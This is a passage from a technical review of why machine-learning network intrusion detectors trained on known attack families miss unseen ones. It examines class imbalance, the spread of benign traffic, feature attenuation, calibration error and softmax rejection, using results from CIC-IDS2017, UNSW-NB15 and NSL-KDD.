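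Research on "long-tailed" image datasets comes closer to the intrusion case, because a few classes supply most of the training images. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested three methods for rejecting images that belong to none of the known classes. They used CIFAR10-LT, a version of CIFAR10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. All three methods tended to reject images from rare known classes, and when they failed to reject images from outside the known classes, they mostly labeled them as common classes.

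Liu and colleagues then derived how a detector trained on imbalanced data differs from one trained on balanced data. Let $i$ stand for "the input belongs to some known class", so that $P(i \mid x)$ is the detector's output and $P(y \mid x, i)$ is the classifier's usual probability for class $y$. The derivation has three steps:

1. The probability that the input belongs to class $y$ is the product of the two, $P(y \mid x, i)\,P(i \mid x)$.
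2. To get the value under balanced data, divide by the class prior $P(y)$ and multiply by a factor $\gamma_y(x)$, which allows for differences in how the inputs of a class are distributed. If there are none, the factor is $1/K$ for $K$ classes.
3. Add up the results for all classes. Since $P(i \mid x)$ is common to every term, it comes out of the sum:

$$P^{\text{bal}}(i \mid x) = \beta(x)\,P(i \mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x, i)}{P(y)}$$

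The bias term $\beta(x)$ is small when the classifier predicts a common class and large when it predicts a rare one. With the 95%, 4% and 1% shares and $\gamma_y = 1/3$, an input classified as benign with 100% probability has $\beta = 1/(3 \times 0.95) = 0.35$. If the detector gave that input a 90% probability of being known, the balanced value would be about 32%, low enough to reject the input. For an input classified as a port scan with 100% probability, $\beta$ is 33, which would push most probabilities above 1. Liu and colleagues therefore learn $\gamma$ during training and penalise totals above 1.

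Liu and colleagues observe that foreign inputs tend to go to common classes, cite earlier work for this tendency and take it as given. The theorem shows how the tendency affects the detector, but does not explain why it occurs. If $\gamma$ is constant, the formula also makes no correction for an input whose probabilities equal the class frequencies, because every ratio in the sum is 1 and $\beta$ is therefore exactly 1. An unseen attack whose predicted probabilities had moved all the way to the best constant would keep whatever probability of being known the detector gave it.

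In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) likewise found that networks confidently put images from unseen classes into common classes. They also tested whether rebalancing methods such as re-weighting and logit adjustment help. Re-weighting makes errors on rare classes count for more during training. Logit adjustment corrects each class's score by the logarithm of its share of the data, which under Bayes' rule completely removes the advantage a class gets from being common.

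The effect of rebalancing depended on how the network treated foreign images. In one set-up, the network learned to give a separate collection of unrelated images equal probabilities for all classes. On CIFAR10-LT, its AUROC for separating foreign images from known ones was 0.898 without rebalancing, 0.893 with re-weighting and 0.895 with logit adjustment. In the other set-up, the unrelated images had their own output class, and logit adjustment raised the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.916. Results on a dataset with 100 classes were similar, with a gain of about one point at most. AUROC does not measure how often a foreign image got a common label, which is closer to the question here. But if the common classes' advantage in the scores were the main obstacle, removing it should have helped more.

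Miao and colleagues got a larger improvement, to 0.933, with a method that also changes the features the network learns, partly by pushing foreign images away from those of common classes. This suggests that imbalance affects the network's internal representation as well as its final scores. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence. In a network trained only on CIFAR10-LT and a set of outlier images, the features of rare classes such as horses and trucks overlapped heavily with those of foreign images. Pretraining the network on a large general image collection reduced the overlap.

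*MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) describes another advantage that common classes can have, this time in medical imaging. Networks often learn longer feature vectors for common classes, so a classifier whose scores depend on length will favour those classes. The method puts all feature vectors on a sphere, so that only their direction affects the scores, and combines classifiers trained for different class mixes with one trained to recognise outliers. The combination lowered false-positive rates on three medical datasets, but the overall figures do not show how much of the improvement came from equalising the lengths.

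### A widely spread class can win without a head start

The most common class in intrusion data is usually also the most varied, and its variety affects classification separately from its frequency. In a simple example, benign traffic and a known attack have equal priors and are described by a single feature. The feature is normally distributed in both classes, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 for benign traffic and mean 5 and standard deviation 1 for the known attack. A new attack then has a value of 12 on this feature.

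The value is 7 units from the attack mean and 12 from the benign mean, so it is nearer to the attack. But measured in standard deviations, it is 7 from the attack mean and only 4 from the benign one. The likelihoods are

$$P(12 \mid \text{benign}) = \frac{1}{3\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-4^2/2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-5}, \qquad P(12 \mid \text{attack}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-7^2/2} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{-12}$$

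Benign scores about 4.9 million times higher than the attack class, even though the value is also very unusual for benign traffic. If both classes had a standard deviation of 3, the attack class would score 196 times higher than benign.

With the unequal spreads, the classifier labels a value as an attack only if it is between about 3.2 and 8.1. It labels everything outside that range benign, however far away. Rebalancing the classes would not change the label for the value 12, because attacks would have to outnumber benign examples by 4.9 million to one. The range shrinks as the share of benign data grows, to between 3.9 and 7.3 at 80% benign. At 95% benign it disappears, and even a typical known attack is labeled benign. The attack label would then require a value more than 19 times as likely under the attack as under benign traffic, and no value is more than 14.3 times as likely.

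Real detectors use dozens of features, which separate known attacks from benign traffic far better than this one does, and their labels don't always follow the two densities. A linear classifier with this one feature makes a single cut between the means and labels everything above it an attack, including the value 12. A decision tree can make a second cut higher up. In a training set with 5,000 examples of each class, about seven benign examples and most likely no attacks would lie above 9, which is enough for a tree to label everything above 9 benign.

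Benign traffic does seem to be spread out in this way. Wilkinson and Thomson found distinct groups in it, while an attack tool tends to produce similar traffic each time. The example applies better to an unseen attack that lies among the unusual benign flows than to one that lies close to a known attack.

### Does the class mix explain the missed attacks?

Souza and colleagues trained a decision tree on about eight attack flows for each benign one, and it still labeled unseen attacks benign. Such errors should be rare without an excess of benign training examples if that excess is their main cause. Their SVM missed fewer unseen attacks, but the class mix can't explain the difference because both classifiers had the same training data.

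The way trees work helps to explain why the surplus of attack examples did not protect this one. Souza and colleagues used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library. With these settings, a tree keeps splitting until each leaf contains training examples of only one class, if the features allow it. Every flow that reaches such a leaf gets that class's label with a probability of 100%. Class shares influence where the tree splits, but a single-class leaf leaves no weak evidence for a prior to outweigh. The label there depends on which training examples happened to fall in that region, as with the seven benign examples above.

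A classifier that gives graded probabilities can label an input benign even when an attack is more likely, because the probability of an attack is split among many classes. If benign has a probability of 0.30 and seven kinds of attack have 0.10 each, the label is benign even though the attacks total 0.70. Adding up the attack probabilities before comparing the total with the benign probability would avoid this.

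Matejek and colleagues trained their networks on equal numbers of benign and attack packets, yet the networks labelled nearly all the withheld password-guessing packets benign. With balanced classes, the best constant prediction is 50% for each label, so a network whose output drifted towards it on unfamiliar packets would be close to a tie. A small imbalance in the network's biases could then give nearly all those packets the same label, but the equal class shares would not make that label benign.

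Class imbalance from removing an attack type can't explain this result. Removing one raises the benign share of the training data, unless the experimenter also removes benign packets to match. But FTP password guessing makes up only 3% of the attack packets, so the data stays almost evenly split without it. DoS Hulk makes up 61%, and removing it could leave the data as much as 72% benign, but the network still caught three quarters of the Hulk packets.

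Matejek and colleagues also trained networks on balanced data from either UNSW-NB15 or CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on the other dataset. Most errors labelled attacks as benign in one of these tests and benign traffic as attacks in the other, which suggests that the class mix was not the main cause. The researchers point to encryption instead. Few benign packets in UNSW-NB15 were encrypted, so networks trained on it had few examples resembling the encrypted benign packets in CIC-IDS2017.

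In a two-class detector, the prior multiplies the odds of "attack" by the same factor for every input, so it does not change the order of the inputs. If an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of benign flows trigger an alarm, as Zaro did, the threshold moves by that factor too, and the detector flags the same flows. If the detector computed Bayes' rule exactly, the ratio of benign to attack examples would not affect Zaro's results. Real detectors only approximate the rule, and class imbalance may give them worse features, as it does with images. But the prior directly favors the more common class only when the threshold stays fixed or the detector picks the class with the highest score.

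There is some evidence that classifiers favor the most common class when the evidence for other classes is weak. Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, trained an XGBoost classifier on NSL-KDD, whose test file includes attack types missing from the training file. *A hybrid machine learning method for increasing the performance of network intrusion detection systems* gives the class counts. Normal connections make up 53% of the training file, DoS attacks 36%, probes 9%, and "remote-to-local" attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, 0.8%. The classifier correctly labeled 83% of DoS records, 64% of probes and 8% of remote-to-local attacks, so recall was lower for the rarer attack classes. However, Alalawi notes that remote-to-local attacks also resemble normal connections more than the other attacks do, which would also lower their recall.

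UNSW-NB15 looks like a good place to separate the two, because researchers have used it with very different class mixes:

| Version of UNSW-NB15 | Benign | Attack | Benign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packets with content | 49,754,073 | 2,458,332 | 95% |
| Training flows in a resampling study | 1,552,663 | 201,052 | 89% |
| The same, after copying examples of rare attacks | 1,552,663 | 401,578 | 79% |
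| The same, after cutting the largest classes instead | 31,313 | 81,291 | 28% |
| The same, with all ten classes made equal | 31,313 | 281,817 | 10% |
| Standard training partition | 56,000 | 119,341 | 32% |
| Standard test partition | 37,000 | 45,332 | 45% |

The packet counts come from Matejek and colleagues, and the four resampling rows come from *Resampling imbalanced data for network intrusion detection datasets*. For the standard partitions, *A hybrid machine learning method* lists the smaller numbers as attacks, apparently because two labels were swapped. An abstract on Wizwand, a site that lists research papers, puts attacks at 64% of the dataset, and UNSW, the university that published the data, gives totals of 175,341 training and 82,332 test records. The counts match both sources only if the larger numbers are the attacks.

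Alalawi trained a two-class XGBoost detector on the standard training partition, withholding one family at a time. It flagged at least 98% of the flows in six of the seven families tested. This is what the head start would predict, because with twice as many attacks as benign flows in training, weak evidence favours "attack". (By the same arithmetic, an unusual benign flow is also more likely to trigger a false alarm.)

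Comparing this with the packet data, which has 20 benign packets for every attack packet, doesn't show that the class mix decides whether a new attack gets through. The packet networks trained on balanced data, and their results for withheld attack types come from CIC-IDS2017. The two experiments also used different inputs, kinds of model and attacks, any of which could explain why one detector caught most new attacks and the other missed so many.

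Fuzzers, the seventh family in Alalawi's experiment, is a counterexample. These attacks send a program random or malformed input to find its faults. Attacks still outnumbered benign flows in the training data when Fuzzers was withheld, yet the detector labelled 60% of the Fuzzers flows benign.

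## Why are some unseen attacks caught and others passed as normal?

A detector usually catches an unseen attack if it shares the features that distinguish the known attacks from benign traffic. The detector tends to label an attack without those features as benign, even if the attack is unusual in other ways. Attacks that resemble benign traffic are more likely to be missed. In three studies on UNSW-NB15, Fuzzers had the lowest detection rate of any attack family, and they are also the hardest to tell from benign traffic. The choice of detector also matters, for reasons that are mostly untested.

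### What a detector learns from the known attacks

Suppose a detector has two features, both scaled so that benign flows average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One is the packet rate, $x_1$, and the other is the number of reset packets, $x_2$, which end a connection abruptly. The known attacks are all floods, with packet rates around 4 and ordinary numbers of resets. A logistic regression gives the probability of an attack as

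$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)}}$$

Training changes each weight in proportion to the average of $(p - y)\,x$ for its feature, where $y$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign flow. Floods have no more resets than benign traffic, so the average for resets is about zero when $w_2 = 0$, and $w_2$ stays near zero. Training might end with $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 0$ and $b = -4$, which gives a typical flood an attack probability of 98% and a typical benign flow 2%.

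An unseen attack with a normal packet rate and a reset count ten standard deviations above normal also gets 2%. The detector gives the reset count no weight, and it associates the lack of flood features with benign traffic. A decision tree would also ignore the reset count, since it splits only on features that help separate the training classes.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation, the attenuation hypothesis, for errors in image recognition. The last layer of a network multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results. Many weights are close to zero, because a feature that matters for one class is often irrelevant to another. An image from an unknown class may have unusual values in the features with near-zero weights, where they barely affect the score. In one example, photographs of a known class had an average score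 of 8.96, against 8.14 for the most confidently misclassified unknown images. The gap was much clearer, at 0.647 against 0.369, when the researchers also compared the features before weighting with the class average.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports the same weakness in anomaly detection, where methods that rely on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of new ones. An image classifier may give an unfamiliar image a low score for every class, but a two-class intrusion detector can't do the same for an unfamiliar attack, because a low attack score is a high benign score.

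Two attack families in Zaro's experiments fit this account well. One of Zaro's benign-only detectors, an isolation forest, scores a flow by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the others. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 61% of port scans and no DDoS flows, so port scans were unusual compared with benign traffic and single DDoS flows were not. XGBoost, trained on benign traffic and the other attack families, caught every withheld DDoS flow but only 10% of withheld port scans. It missed most port scans despite their difference from benign traffic, presumably because they also lacked the features of the known attacks.

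### Withheld families in UNSW-NB15

Alalawi's XGBoost detector missed 60% of the withheld Fuzzers flows but almost none from the six other families. To find out why, Alalawi trained random forests to tell each family from the other attacks, and then from benign traffic. A higher AUROC means the family is easier to separate. The table starts with the family least separable from benign traffic.

| Family | AUROC against benign | AUROC against other attacks | Recall when withheld (%) | Recall when in training (%) | Mean benign probability when withheld (%) |
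|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 0.942 | 0.98 | 40 | 90 | 59 |
| Shellcode | 0.998 | 0.99 | 99 | 99 | 8 |
| Exploits | 0.998 | 0.93 | 98 | 99 | 7 |
| Worms | 0.999 | 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.999 | 0.97 | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| DoS | 0.999 | 0.89 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Backdoor | 0.999 | 0.84 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Distance from the known attacks does not alone explain which families the detector missed. It caught at least 99% of both Shellcode and Worms, which are at least as far from the known attacks as Fuzzers. Fuzzers differs in its AUROC against benign traffic, which is 0.942, compared with 0.997 or more for every other family. Alalawi calls this an association rather than a demonstrated mechanism, because the margin is modest and the analysis does not control for other differences between the families. Since Fuzzers was the only one of the seven families that the detector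 failed on, any other trait unique to it would fit the data equally well.

Resemblance to benign traffic also can't explain the whole drop. With Fuzzers in the training data, the detector caught 90% of them, so the features do distinguish most Fuzzers flows from benign ones. At least half of all Fuzzers flows were caught when the detector had trained on Fuzzers examples and missed when it hadn't. Training on the other families alone didn't teach the detector to use the features that separate those flows from benign traffic.

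The mean benign probability of 59% includes both caught and missed flows. Since the caught ones must be below 50%, the missed ones average somewhere between 65% and 98%. Alalawi also tried recalibration, which adjusts a trained detector's probabilities to fit a labelled sample. Recall on Fuzzers was 0.34 afterwards, even though the sample included Fuzzers. Recalibration works on the scores the detector already computes, so it can't use a feature the detector ignores.

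The high recall on the other families may be partly due to how the dataset's makers labelled the attacks. According to *Analysis and Detection against Network Attacks in the Overlapping Phenomenon* (2023), the Analysis, Backdoor, DoS, Exploits and Fuzzers classes share some identical records. Removing Backdoor from the training data can therefore leave some of its flows in under another label. Backdoor, DoS and Exploits also have the lowest AUROC against other attacks in Alalawi's table, which is consistent with overlap. Shellcode and Worms are far more distinct, though, so shared records probably don't explain why the detector caught them.

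In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) withheld each of the nine UNSW-NB15 attack families in turn when training a small neural network. Fuzzers again came last, with an AUROC of 0.852, while every other family scored at least 0.952. Five other methods also did badly on Fuzzers. Exploits was slightly worse by another measure, since a threshold that catches 95% of its flows would also flag 42% of benign flows, compared with 39% for Fuzzers. Recall on Fuzzers was 90% in Alalawi's experiment when the training data included it, so Santillana's conclusion that Fuzzers has no signature in flow data for any method to find is too strong.

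Santillana's network classified unseen attacks very differently on CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. On CIC-IDS2017, it labelled an average of 94.5% of the flows in each of seven withheld families as normal and 5.5% as known attacks, though two of the families had only one and five test flows. On UNSW-NB15, it assigned 55% of unseen attack flows to a known attack class with a probability of at least 50%, and only about 7.5% to the normal class with a probability that high. Overlap between the UNSW-NB15 attack families would produce this difference.

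Among the larger attack families in CIC-IDS2017, port scans had the lowest AUROC, 0.426, which is worse than guessing. Santillana argues that a single flow from a port scan looks like an ordinary client connecting to a port, and that the scan becomes visible only across many flows. But when Santillana retrained the network with labelled port scans in the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.991. Single flows must therefore contain enough information to separate a scan from benign traffic, at least in this dataset.

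### Distance from the known attacks

An older study, *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021), explains the misses by how much an attack differs from other attacks. It withheld each of the nine attack families from the training data of a random forest and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network. It used the full UNSW-NB15 data and a second version, extracted from the same captured traffic, with 43 features in NetFlow, a common format for flow records. The table gives the detection rate for each withheld family in percent.

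| Withheld family | MLP, original features | Random forest, original features | MLP, NetFlow features | Random forest, NetFlow features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 90.3 | 94.4 | 81.5 | 59.3 |
| Fuzzers | 20.1 | 14.8 | 76.2 | 51.3 |
| Generic | 95.9 | 59.1 | over 99 | 99.1 |
| Reconnaissance | 91.8 | 89.1 | over 99 | 99.6 |
| DoS | 92.8 | 96.9 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| Analysis | 84.4 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
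| Backdoor | 99.0 | 99.6 | 97.3 | 99.5 |
| Shellcode | 97.2 | 90.8 | 98.6 | 95.9 |
| Worms | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

To explain the low detection rates, Sarhan and colleagues computed the Wasserstein distance between the training data and the test data for each feature. This distance is the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, based on how much of the data moves and how far. On the original features, the average distance was about 0.2 for most attack families, 0.5 for Fuzzers and Exploits, and 1.0 for Generic. They conclude that detectors miss attacks whose features differ too much from those of known attacks.

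The paper's results only loosely fit the idea that detectors miss more of an attack class when its distance is greater. Generic had the largest distance, and the random forest caught only 59% of it, but the MLP caught 96%. Exploits had the same distance as Fuzzers, and both detectors caught at least 90% of Exploits.

The distance also depends on how large a family is. The test data contains every class and the training data lacks one, so suppose that the withheld family makes up a share $\pi$ of the test data and that the rest is distributed like the training data. For a single feature, with $F$ as the cumulative distribution, the distance is then

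$$W = \int |F_{\text{test}}(x) - F_{\text{train}}(x)|\,dx = \pi \int |F_{\text{family}}(x) - F_{\text{train}}(x)|\,dx$$

A rare attack family gets a small distance however unusual its traffic is. The three families with large distances, Generic (215,481 flows), Exploits (44,525) and Fuzzers (24,246), are also the three largest attack families by the class counts in Zoghi and Serpen (2021), *UNSW-NB15 Computer Security Dataset*. Worms has 174 flows. Because the distance partly reflects family size, I would not put much weight on it as evidence against Alalawi's explanation.

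Sarhan and colleagues' random forest flagged between 0.33% and 0.38% of benign flows when it was trained on Fuzzers and any one other attack family was withheld. It flagged 0.06% when Fuzzers were withheld. Most of its false alarms therefore seem to come from a region where Fuzzers and benign flows mix, which the forest labels benign if it has seen no examples of Fuzzers. A forest trained on Fuzzers catches some of them only by also flagging benign flows in that region.

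Detection changed a great deal when the features changed. With NetFlow features, the MLP caught 76% of withheld Fuzzers flows, up from 20%, while both detectors caught a smaller share of Exploits flows. The features may not explain the whole difference, because the share of benign flows also rose from 87% in the original version to 96% in the NetFlow version. Still, whether an attack resembles benign traffic depends on what the detector measures. For instance, an attack on a gas pipeline that keeps the pressure within normal values is hard to notice from pressure alone.

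### The same flows, a different detector

Whether a detector catches an unseen attack depends on the model as well as the data. In Zaro's experiments on CIC-IDS2017, the two tree ensembles caught about 98% of withheld DoS flows and the two neural networks about 4%, although all four had the same training families, test flows and target false-positive rate. All four also separated known attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly. They must have separated them in different ways, and the difference mattered only for attacks outside the training data.

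Several explanations are plausible, and Zaro tested none of them:

- A tree cuts one feature at a time, and each cut applies to everything beyond it. If a flow exceeds a threshold that the tree learned from DDoS, it can get the attack label whatever its other features are. A network adds up evidence from all the features, so the ones in which DoS looks benign can outweigh the one it shares with DDoS.
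- A random forest considers only a random selection of features at each split, which forces it to use features that are redundant for the known attacks. Some of these may be the ones that reveal a new attack. This would also help to explain why the forest caught 57% of withheld brute-force flows and XGBoost 4%.
- The networks received the logarithms of the features, which compress extreme values. A packet rate 100 times higher than another is only 4.6 higher on this scale. Trees depend only on the order of the values, so a logarithm would make practically no difference to them.
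- The networks were small and had little training.

Trees are not better on every dataset. On UNSW-NB15, Sarhan and colleagues' MLP caught an average of 85.5% of the withheld attacks, compared with 80.7% for their random forest, and it also caught more with the NetFlow features. Santillana found no reliable difference between networks and XGBoost on UNSW-NB15. On CIC-IDS2017, XGBoost had a higher AUROC than the network for all five attack families with enough test flows. For port scans, XGBoost scored 0.830 and the network scored 0.426. The advantage of trees may be related to the attacks or features in the CIC data.

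### Transfer often works in only one direction

Resemblance between attacks isn't all that matters, because training on attack A and testing on B often doesn't work about as well as the reverse. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) found this in *Detecting Novel Application Layer Cybervariants using Supervised Learning*. They extracted individual web requests from the two CIC datasets, with 103 features per request. They trained four kinds of classifier on benign requests plus a single attack, then tested each classifier on benign requests plus a different attack.

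The clearest results are for two web attacks in CIC-IDS2017, password guessing and cross-site scripting. Gaussian naive Bayes, which fits a bell curve to each feature in each class, had an F1 of 0.967 on password guessing after training on cross-site scripting. After training on password guessing, its F1 on cross-site scripting was at most 0.14. Oddly, its F1 on password guessing was only 0.571 when it had trained on that same attack. False alarms lower F1 as well as misses, so this low score doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier missed many attacks.

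This asymmetry can arise when one attack is more varied than the other. Suppose benign flows have packet rates up to 100, attack A ranges from 200 to 2,000, and attack B from 1,000 to 2,000. A decision tree puts its cut midway between the nearest examples of the two classes. A tree trained on A therefore cuts at 150 and catches all of B. A tree trained on B cuts at 550 and misses every A flow between 200 and 550, which is 19% of them if the rates are evenly spread.

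Zaro's neural networks show the same pattern. They caught DDoS after training on DoS, but mostly missed DoS after training on DDoS. In CIC-IDS2017, the DoS flows come from several tools and the DDoS flows come from one. However, the tree ensembles did well in both directions, so the greater variety of the DoS attacks cannot cause the asymmetry by itself.

Van de Bijl and colleagues also trained classifiers on every combination of the known variants, and more variants did not always help. In CIC-IDS2017, training on the DoS tool Hulk alone gave the best detection of LOIC, the tool behind the DDoS attack, with an F1 of 0.999. It also gave the best detection of GoldenEye, another DoS tool. This is only weak support for training on fewer attacks, because van de Bijl and colleagues picked the best of 31 combinations after seeing the results, which an operator facing a new attack can't do.

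On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Van de Bijl and colleagues' random forest had an F1 of zero on four of the six unseen DoS and DDoS variants, whichever combination they used. Zaro's forest caught at least 99.9% of withheld DoS and DDoS flows from a corrected release of the same dataset. Van de Bijl and colleagues blame their result on the excess of benign requests in their training data, but they did not rebalance it to check. The two studies also used different inputs and thresholds.

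All four of their classifiers did poorly on botnet traffic. The best F1 was 0.46 on the 2017 data and zero on the 2018 data. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* attributes its own failure on botnet flows to the bots' infrequent contact with their controller, which is unlike the floods and scans in training. Its method also missed the infiltration attack, which imitates ordinary web sessions. Either explanation would account for these misses, so they can't show which one matters more.

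### The variety of benign traffic

Unseen attacks are more likely to pass as benign when benign traffic is varied. For example, benign flows might form two groups, short lookups and long downloads, while all known attacks are floods far from both. A new attack of medium length would fall in the gap between the two benign groups. It would resemble no benign flow, but the detector would still label it benign because no training example led it to draw a boundary there.

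Wilkinson and Thomson's clustering suggests that such groups are real. Their finer method found 5 groups in the benign traffic of UNSW-NB15, 75 in NSL-KDD and 35 in CIC-IDS2017, many of them tiny. They then ranked the features by how much each contributed to recognising a group. The rankings for two of the UNSW-NB15 groups had a similarity of only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The features that mark a flow as benign can therefore differ from one group to another.

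With a separate label for each benign group, a random forest's accuracy stayed at 86.8% on UNSW-NB15, 72.1% on NSL-KDD and 99.6% on CIC-IDS2017. This is unsurprising because a closed-set classifier must still assign any flow that falls between the groups to one of its classes. Such a flow is labelled "benign 1" or "benign 2" instead of "benign", and none of these labels raises an alarm.

Wilkinson and Thomson suggested that attacks could go undetected between the benign groups, but they did not test this by withholding any attacks. The NSL-KDD result weakly suggests that finer labels would not reveal them, since the dataset's standard test file includes attack types missing from the training file. A proper test would withhold one attack family at a time, with and without the split into groups, and count how many of that family's flows get any benign label.

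## Can the classifier tell that it does not know?

A classifier's own probabilities usually don't show that an input belongs to an unseen class. Even a classifier whose probabilities are accurate on familiar data can label new attacks benign with high confidence, so a rule that rejects low-confidence answers misses them. Other methods check whether an input lies close to the training data. Some of these catch most of the new attacks in a test, though often at a false-positive rate well above 1%. Two of the best results come from methods that were trained on unlabelled examples of the new attacks.

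### Confidence when the attacks are new

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the labels it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of any mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ predictions by confidence, divide them into groups, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

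Group $b$ contains $n_b$ predictions with mean confidence $\text{conf}_b$, and a fraction $\text{acc}_b$ of them are correct. Suppose half of the predictions have a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.97, and the other half have a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06.

In August 2026, Alalawi reported this measure for a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost detector, all trained on part of the NSL-KDD training file. On other records from the same file, the error was at most 0.007. On the official test file, which adds 17 attack types, it was 0.170 for the random forest, 0.206 for XGBoost and 0.209 for logistic regression.

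Weighting XGBoost's recall for each class by that class's share of the test file gives an accuracy of about 77%. Its confidence was above its accuracy throughout, so a calibration error of 0.206 means that its average confidence was about 98%. At that level of confidence, about one label in fifty should have been wrong, but almost one in four was.

The error was largest on the benign class, at 0.203, compared with 0.116 for remote-to-local attacks, 0.065 for DoS and 0.034 for probes. These figures measure the gap between the predicted probability of a class and how often it occurs. About 43% of the test records are benign, so XGBoost must have given "benign" an average probability of roughly 63%.

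New attack types may not be the only cause of the poor calibration on NSL-KDD's test file. Remote-to-local attacks make up 0.8% of the training file and about 13% of the test file. A detector that confidently labeled even the known types of these attacks as normal would seem well calibrated on the training file, where they are rare, and badly calibrated on the test file. On UNSW-NB15, whose official training and test files have the same attack categories, the calibration error was only 0.025 to 0.068. Alalawi attributes the difference to the new attack types, because a separate classifier could tell test data from training data fairly well on both datasets (AUROC 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15). But NSL-KDD's official split changes both the attack types and the class shares, so it can't be used to measure how much each contributes.

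Recalibrating the probabilities using familiar data did not help. Alalawi tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by one number chosen on held-out data. The error stayed at 0.208 for XGBoost and rose from 0.170 to 0.205 for the random forest. Recalibrating with labelled samples from the test file did reduce the error, but nobody has labelled samples of an attack when it first appears.

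A detector can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) on live traffic and still be confidently wrong about a rare new attack. If the attack makes up 0.1% of the traffic and the detector labels all the attack traffic benign with 99% confidence, the ECE rises by only about 0.001.

### Rejecting answers with a low probability

The simplest way to add "unknown" to a classifier is to reject an input if its highest softmax probability is below a threshold $\tau$. Zaro tested this rule on a random forest and an XGBoost model with one class per known attack family. A flow triggered an alarm if its most probable class was an attack, or if its most probable class was benign with a probability below $\tau$.

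The rule turns out to be the same as a threshold on the total probability of attack. Let $p_0$ be the probability of benign:

- If benign wins, the highest probability is $p_0$. The condition $p_0 < \tau$ is then the same as $1 - p_0 > 1 - \tau$.
- If an attack class wins, the flow triggers an alarm whatever $\tau$ is. Since another class has a higher probability than benign, $p_0$ must be below one half. For any $\tau$ of at least 0.5, a threshold of $1 - \tau$ on $1 - p_0$ therefore flags the flow too.

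Rejection therefore only lowers the attack probability needed for an alarm and adds no new evidence about whether a flow is unfamiliar. A flow with a 97% probability of being benign is treated the same whether the other 3% belongs to one attack class or is spread over five. Zaro compared the two scores at a 1% false-positive rate and found identical detection rates in every run, for both models and all six families.

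The table gives the detection rate for each withheld family in CIC-IDS2017 in percent, with the change in percentage points from Zaro's two-class detectors.

| Withheld family | Random forest | Change | XGBoost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.3 | −0.5 | 95.8 | −2.1 |
| DDoS | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Port scan | 27.1 | −21.0 | 13.1 | +3.4 |
| Brute force | 57.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −3.6 |
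| Botnet | 91.0 | −3.0 | 89.9 | +69.3 |
| Web attack | 28.1 | −30.7 | 16.9 | +8.2 |
| Mean | 67.0 | −9.2 | 52.7 | +12.5 |

Almost all of XGBoost's improvement is in botnet traffic, which has only 221 test flows per run and gave very unstable results in the two-class experiments. The mean gain over the other five families is 1.2 points. The changes must also come from training on separate attack classes, because the two-class detectors already used a threshold on the probability of attack.

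Matejek and colleagues got worse results with softmax rejection on packets. They used the highest probability to separate withheld attack packets from familiar traffic of both classes. For their transformer, a network that relates every byte of a packet to the others, the AUROC was 0.40 for FTP password guessing, 0.32 for infiltration and 0.19 for SSH password guessing. Values below 0.5 mean that the highest probability was usually higher for the new attacks than for familiar packets. Their convolutional network did better, with values between 0.66 and 0.79.

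The energy score, $-\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, is one possible fix because it keeps the overall level of the scores $z_j$, which softmax discards. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 give an energy of about −2.5, and lowering all three by ten raises it to about 7.5, so a high energy would expose an input that fits every class badly. But the energy score did no better than softmax in Matejek and colleagues' tests, with AUROCs of 0.41, 0.30 and 0.18 for the transformer. The withheld packets evidently did not get low scores for both classes. This would happen if their unusual features had little weight in the final layer, as Rabinowitz and colleagues propose for images.

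### Drawing a boundary around each class

A closed-set classifier's regions extend without limit, so another approach is to give each class a bounded region and label everything outside them unknown.

In 2017, Cruz and colleagues used a modified support vector machine, the W-SVM, that can label an input "unknown". An ordinary SVM can give a class a probability near 100% even when the input is far from any training example. The W-SVM uses a Weibull distribution, from the statistics of extreme values, to make the probability of a class fall to zero with distance from its training data. If no class's probability reaches a chosen threshold, the W-SVM labels the input "unknown".

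They compared the two on KDD'99 after removing duplicate records, with the individual attack types as classes. Without rejection, the ordinary SVM classified 91.1% of the test records correctly and the W-SVM 90.1%. With a threshold on the probabilities, both reached 91.5%. The bounded regions therefore did not improve overall accuracy, but this figure mostly reflects performance on known classes, which made up more than 95% of the test records.

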